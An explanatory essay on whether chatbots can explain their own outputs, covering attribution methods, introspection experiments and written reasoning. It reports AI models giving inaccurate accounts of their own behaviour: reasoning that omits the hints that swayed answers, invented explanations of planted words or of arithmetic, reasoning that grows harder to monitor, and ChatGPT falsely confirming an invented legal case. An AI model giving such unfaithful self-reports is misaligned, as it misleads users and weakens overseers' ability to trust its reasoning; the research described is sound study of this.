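Attribution graphs describe what happens between the input and the output. Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025 and applied it to its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method builds on the idea that concepts correspond to patterns spread over many neurons.

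Researchers first train a replacement for part of the network. It uses a much larger set of features in place of the model's neurons, and only a few features are active at any moment. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, the software records the active features and adds correction terms for the replacement's errors. It then calculates how strongly each input token and feature contributed to later features and to the next token. Finally, it drops the weak connections, and people label and group the remaining features.

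For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

In another experiment, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, and that line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". So although the model produces one token at a time, an early word can depend partly on a word the model hasn't written yet. Scores for the words of the prompt would not have revealed this.

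Anthropic's researchers estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they aren't typical. Understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. For a smaller research model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original only half the time, so the graphs need correction terms, which a person can't interpret.

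The graphs treat the attention pattern as given, so they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there. Each graph also explains only one token.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to score a model's internal parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, is about learning to attribute outputs to a model's internal representations and weights. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for internal features with the effects of changing those features. The scores predicted the effect of adding a feature better than chance, but not the effect of removing one. This may be because other parts of the network make up for a missing feature. The scores came from a probe, a simple predictor trained on the features, so they may describe the probe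 better than the model.

### When the test is at fault

Most of these checks delete part of the input. A message with half its words missing may look unlike anything in the training data, so the model's reaction to it may be poor evidence of how it handled the full message. One remedy is a soft test, which randomly blanks out tokens with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. In a test of whether the important words are sufficient, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of staying.

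Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. An attribution method that gives every token a score of 0.9 does not show which tokens matter, but the test keeps 90 per cent of the input, so the output hardly changes and the method gets an excellent result. A more selective method with an average score of 0.3 may get a worse result because the test keeps far fewer tokens.

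They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the input on average. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, and the target is to keep half of them. The average is 0.35, which is too low. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5, without changing the order of the tokens.

Huang and Chan used the corrected tests to compare several attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models. One was their own new method, which combines gradients with attention. It did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those words. So whether one method appears more faithful than another depends partly on which test the researchers chose.

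They also point out that blanking out a word both removes its content and shifts the model's attention to other words. A test that lets attention shift measures how the model performs without the word, while one that freezes attention measures more directly what the word contributed to the original output. The frozen version is probably closer to what users mean when they ask about a sentence a chatbot has already written.

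### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LERG | Probabilities for many altered messages | Which words of the message made this reply likely? | Delete the top words, or keep only those |
| Contrastive attribution | Probabilities, logits or gradients | Why this word and not that one? | Known grammar, and whether people can predict the model's choice |
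| CELL | Many replies and a score | What change to the prompt would have changed the reply? | How often an edit works |
| ContextCite | Probabilities and the full context | Which passages led to this statement? | Remove the passages |
| AT2 | The same, plus attention weights | Which passages or reasoning steps led to this statement? | Remove the passages or steps |
| OLMoTrace | The training data | Where do these words occur in the training text? | The match is exact, but its effect is untested |
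| Attribution graphs | The weights and a trained replacement | Which internal features led to this token? | Change the features in the original model |

A user in a chat window can't supply most of what the second column lists, and can't freeze the first half of a reply and rerun the rest. CELL comes closest to something a user could do by hand, but it may need dozens of replies, and it can edit only the text the user controls. An operator can do more, particularly with a model whose weights are public. In May 2025, Anthropic helped release software for drawing attribution graphs of open models, but someone still has to interpret the graphs.

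Even with access, someone has to turn the results into a reason, because most of these methods return a list of words, passages or features with numbers attached. Suppose ContextCite gives a high score to the supermarket's request for surprising tips, and a contrastive test shows that the request raised the odds of "faster" over "slower". The supermarket then knows which line to rewrite. The user still doesn't know whether the claim about bread is true, but has a good reason to check it, because a request for surprising tips can make the chatbot more likely to write a surprising sentence, whether true or false.

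## What a chatbot's explanation of itself is worth

Few users can apply these methods, so someone who wants a reason for a strange sentence will usually ask the chatbot. The reply may be useful if they want evidence that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, and they can check it like any other claim about bread. If they want to know what made the chatbot write the sentence, the value of the reply depends on whether the chatbot has any information about that.

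### What the next turn has to go on

When the user sends "Why did you say that?", the model receives the whole conversation again, including the system prompt. It doesn't receive the probabilities at each step, the other tokens the software could have drawn, or the temperature. If the model wrote out reasoning before its reply, the operator's software may have removed it from the conversation.

If two different events produce the same text, the model will explain them in the same way, apart from chance variation, because it receives the same input in both cases. Suppose a reply claims that bread goes stale faster in the freezer. The model may have picked "freezer" by chance, a bug may have kept it from picking "refrigerator", or someone may have edited the reply. The model's explanation can't show which of these happened.

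A chatbot's explanation can still contain real evidence. If the supermarket's system prompt asks for surprising tips, the model receives that request again with the user's question and can quote it in its reply. Grok may have done something like this in May 2025, when it wrote to a user that its creators had instructed it to address "white genocide". But the presence of a line in the prompt doesn't show that it affected the earlier reply, and a chatbot doesn't test this when it writes its next one.

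The model can also use more than the words of the conversation. To process the conversation, the network recalculates its internal numbers for all the earlier tokens, or the software retrieves stored copies. The user's new question doesn't change these numbers, because attention in a chatbot's network doesn't use later tokens to calculate the numbers for earlier ones. The numbers at the word "stale" that made "faster" more likely than "slower" are therefore present again, and the network can use some of them while it generates the explanation.

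When a model explains an earlier answer, it has access to only part of the calculation behind that answer, depending on the layer. Suppose the preference for "faster" takes shape in layer 50 of a network with 80 layers. For every token of the explanation, the attention in layers 51 to 80 can read that result. If something takes shape only in layer 80, no later token can read it, because the attention in layer 80 works with the output of layer 79. We need experiments to find out whether a model uses the results it can read when someone asks about its reasons.

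### The argument that the reasons are always invented

A popular argument holds that a chatbot keeps only the text it has written, and nothing else of the process that produced it, so its explanation can match that process only by coincidence. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a more careful version. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model generates the explanation by running the same next-token procedure again. The explanation can reflect the mechanism behind the output only if the model can draw on the training data, weights or internal numbers that were involved.

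According to Sarkar, asking a chatbot for an answer and an explanation in a single message may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no special connection to the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

The argument is valid, but its "if" may not hold, because later tokens can read part of the earlier calculation and a model could in principle draw on it. Sarkar's argument is stronger for training data. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins using reward scores and a search of its training examples, and an ordinary follow-up question gives the model access to neither.

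Another reason for doubt is that models learn to explain from texts in which people explain things to each other. The people who rate replies in post-training can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it matches the network's calculation. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of them. Of these, 86 contained illustrations such as examples, and 79 listed contributing factors.

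People explain things this way too. Someone who shares out a pizza to explain 12 divided by 4 doesn't claim to have worked it out that way. No explanation in the sample struck a majority of raters as misleading, so explanations in this style can be good. They are designed to help a reader understand the answer, which doesn't require describing where the answer came from.

### A word the model had not chosen

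In October 2025, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* announced a direct test of whether a model uses its earlier internal states. In the test, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the experimenter gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply instead of letting it answer. The experimenter then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

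Lindsey then reran the conversation with one hidden change. He added a pattern of numbers representing "bread" to the network's internal states at the tokens of the original sentence, before the inserted reply. To find the pattern, he had recorded the network's internal numbers for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

The text of the conversation was identical, but Claude now disowned the word less often. The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Patterns for unrelated words didn't have the same effect, so a disturbance alone wasn't enough. Adding the right pattern after the inserted reply didn't have the effect either, so it mattered that the pattern was there before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or absent in the other models.

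If Claude had relied only on the text, its answers would not have changed. So the claim that a chatbot keeps only its words is wrong for these models, at least in this task. Lindsey suggests that a circuit compares the word in the reply with what the earlier states predicted. This comparison could help a model detect that "freezer" was an unlikely word.

But when Claude accepted the planted word as its own, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so odd that Claude abandoned it within the same reply. In another example, it confidently gave a more plausible one. Neither explanation mentioned the real cause, which was a researcher's intervention. So an answer to "Did you mean to say that?" can depend on an internal state even when the answer to "Why?" is invented.

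In a later experiment, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler form of the question, asking models whether earlier text in their replies was their own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned inserted text that went against its usual preferences in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the researchers had put it. It never disowned text it had written. If half of all replies contained inserted text, a reply that the model claimed as its own would still have a 39 to 48 per cent chance of containing some. Under these conditions, a denial would be strong evidence that text had been inserted, but a claim of authorship would be very weak evidence that it had not.

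Models also show signs of recognising their own text when nobody asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models concentrate their probabilities on fewer tokens when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The models could also report that someone else had written part of their reply, but through a different mechanism. A model can therefore react to a fact about its own text through one mechanism and answer a question about that fact through another. Because Lindsey also ran the "bread" experiment, this study isn't an independent confirmation of it.

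### Noticing something without identifying it

In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that he might plant a "thought" in its network, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the planted concept and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials where nothing was planted.

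The success rate depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, planting a concept raised the share of positive answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that Claude had noticed the concept itself. A user who types "Why did you say that?" gives a model even less help in finding a relevant state.

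In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) independently repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. They planted the concepts in different layers, and the table shows the rates for the most successful layers.

| Model | Noticed something | Named the concept correctly | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
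| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported a planted thought in the runs without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But when the researchers did plant a concept, the models' wrong guesses were unrelated to it. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than the near misses we would expect if they had partly read the concept, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly but have little access to its content.

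In a second experiment, they replaced the model's earlier reply, normally "Ok", with the planted word. With this clue, Qwen named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often, but noticed the planting at most 11.4 points more often. The models apparently noticed that something was unusual through one process and identified it through another, which relied partly on reading their own words.

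Some of Qwen's apparent noticing of planted thoughts is just a tendency to answer yes. With a concept planted in layer 30, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In that layer, it reported its own planted thoughts more often than either of these, so the tendency doesn't explain everything. In many other layers, it was as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself, so the results there are no evidence of self-knowledge.

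The prompt also affects a model's self-reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a finding that accurate information about how introspection might work raised a model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the opposite for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, whose accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent when it received such information. A company therefore can't assume that adding this information to the system prompt will make its chatbot's self-reports more reliable.

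Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. So people also invent reasons, and do so sincerely. This is a good reason to trust people's explanations less, but it doesn't make a chatbot's any more accurate.

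### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Planting a concept is artificial, and it would be better to compare an ordinary explanation with the calculation behind it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, does this for a simple sum. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two routes, used at the same time, to get 95. One estimated the result, while the other worked out from 6 and 9 that the last digit had to be 5.

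When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from texts that teach it and developed its own way of adding while learning to predict numbers, and nothing in its training forced the explanation to match the method.

The school method is a good justification, since anyone can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95. But it is a false causal explanation, and the user can't tell, because the method the chatbot actually used gives the same answer. The explanation about starch could have the same defect.

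### Training models to report on themselves

Lindsey sets three requirements for a self-report besides being true. First, it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that writes "I am a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training. Second, the state must influence the report directly, not only through words the model has already written. Third, the network must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for this last requirement.

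Training can improve some reports of this kind. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who gave a model a little extra training in detecting planted concepts. The model then detected up to 95.5 per cent of them and correctly named 71.2 per cent, including concepts that had not appeared in the training. It raised no false alarms. The low rates in untrained models may therefore reflect a lack of training more than a fixed limit.

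Lindsey also describes a study by Plunkett and others in which models came closer to explaining their choices. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. A model might learn to give a flat's price twice as much weight as its size. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing their own decisions, and further training improved the reports. For such decisions, a user who asked "What mattered most to you?" could get a true answer.

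In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the concept or set the weights. Nobody knows the right answer for the bread sentence. Developers can train a model on cases with known causes and hope that it also becomes more accurate about other cases, but they can't check this directly for ordinary sentences. If they reward explanations merely because people find them convincing, the explanations may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

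### Whether the reasons help people predict the chatbot

An explanation that leaves out the mechanism can still be useful if it helps us predict what the chatbot will do next. If the chatbot justifies the bread sentence by saying that cold makes starch recrystallise, we would expect it to advise against refrigerating rolls as well.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied this question with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others were reasons GPT-4 gave after answering.

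| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a point, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Volunteers always saw the explanation on their second attempt, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having already thought about the question.

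The volunteers' notes help explain the result. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that offer eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about whether only a few students could count on lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail misled people. One explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted GPT-4's answer about police officers.

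Hong and Roth also had language models predict GPT-4's later answers. Reasons that GPT-4 gave after an answer raised a weaker model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by 15.6. Step-by-step reasoning helped about as much. So the explanations contained information about those later answers, although the human volunteers made little use of it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and yes-or-no questions are simpler than most conversations.

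A model's ability to predict its own behaviour doesn't show that it knows its own mechanism. Lindsey describes experiments by Binder and others in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. This advantage may come from similarity rather than inside knowledge. Song and others found that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. In the same way, a twin may guess what we will order in a restaurant without access to our thoughts.

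### Reasoning written before the answer

Many chatbots now write out reasoning before they answer. Unlike reasons given afterwards, this text can help cause the answer, because it is part of the model's input while the model writes the answer. If the council's chatbot first writes that the user has 12,000 euros, that the limit is 10,000 and that the claim therefore fails, these sentences may have led to the verdict. An engineer can test this by changing the limit in the reasoning to 15,000 and letting the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on that figure.

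A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, but justified that choice with arguments about the question. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann's summary, the explanations never mentioned the bias. These models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to, whereas companies now train models to reason before they answer.

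Anthropic tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In most of these cases, the reasoning left out something important to the answer.

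The result may not apply equally to every kind of influence. A model can act on a hint without writing anything about it, because the hint is already in its input. For a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results to use later. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about steps the model had to write down than about a suggestion it could follow silently, such as the request for surprising tips.

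A chatbot's written reasoning may not become a better source of information. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it is less able to tell what the model is doing. Some chatbots also show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit even more.

Users may also read too much into what they see. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before each reply. One panel emphasised empathy, and the other expertise and reliable knowledge. A third group saw no panel.

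The "thinking" played no part in producing the chatbot's advice, because it came from a separate prompt and the prompt for the advice was the same in all three groups. Yet the group that saw claims of expertise gave average ratings for understanding and trust of 71.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 61.7 in the group without a panel. Average ratings for empathy were 55.6 in the group that saw the emotional panel and 45.8 in the group without a panel. One participant wrote that the thinking "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources".

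Some participants found the emotional version fake or patronising, and others disliked the wait. But the experiment shows that people can trust a reply more because of a display that tells them nothing about how the reply was produced. Companies that show real reasoning should expect the same effect when that reasoning is incomplete.

### What the chatbot could write instead

Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should respond with a disclaimer that includes the words "I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". A simpler version would be "I don't remember how I decided that." Either reply would prevent a false account of what caused the chatbot's answer, and users might gradually learn that a chatbot doesn't remember making decisions as a person does.

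Experiments since 2024 show that models sometimes have access to their earlier states, so a chatbot's flat denial that it has such access is hard to defend. The denial would also be an ungrounded self-report, since the model would write it whatever its internal states were, and it would frustrate the many people who type "Why?" to get evidence.

Sarkar wants the chatbot to add something after its refusal and disclaimer, such as arguments for and against its previous statement. It would make clear that these arguments don't explain how it arrived at the statement. Sarkar cites research in which people reasoned better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions. Listing arguments on both sides could work well for a matter of opinion, but for the bread sentence it might make a well-supported fact look doubtful or a false claim about freezers look credible.

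Labelling the explanation as a guess is a milder remedy. The chatbot could write that the request for surprising tips may have played a part, which is honest and gives an operator something to test. But if every explanation carries the same label, readers can't use it to tell good guesses from bad ones. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations that barely improved their predictions, and the study didn't test whether a word like "possibly" would have prevented this.

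The chatbot could also treat "Why did you say that?" as a request for justification and sources, which is what many users want. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang and others in which users were more satisfied with references after a reply than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation. A link also lets people check a claim without relying on the model's description of itself, whereas an explanation without sources can make them more likely to accept an error.

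Sources help only if something other than the model's own assurance supports them. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, seeking confirmation rather than an account of the mechanism, had asked ChatGPT itself whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it.

Sarkar regards citations like those in Microsoft's Copilot as true explanations because they rely on something separate from the model. But a citation helps explain what caused a reply only if the software retrieved the cited page beforehand and the page influenced the reply.

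Operators can also have the software test what caused a sentence. When a user asks about a sentence, the software could rerun the model without certain parts of the context, as ContextCite does, and give the chatbot the results to put into words. The explanation would then be based on an experiment. The experiment takes extra computation, covers only causes in the context, and might reveal instructions that the operator wants to keep secret. The chatbot could also describe the results badly, so the interface should show the figures next to its description.

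Until then, a modest reply to the question about bread might be: "I can't tell exactly what led to that sentence. My instructions ask for surprising tips, which may have influenced it. Bread does go stale faster in the refrigerator, and this page explains why." The operator would have to let the chatbot mention its instructions. The user should still open the link, because the same model wrote both the claim and the assurance that it is true.
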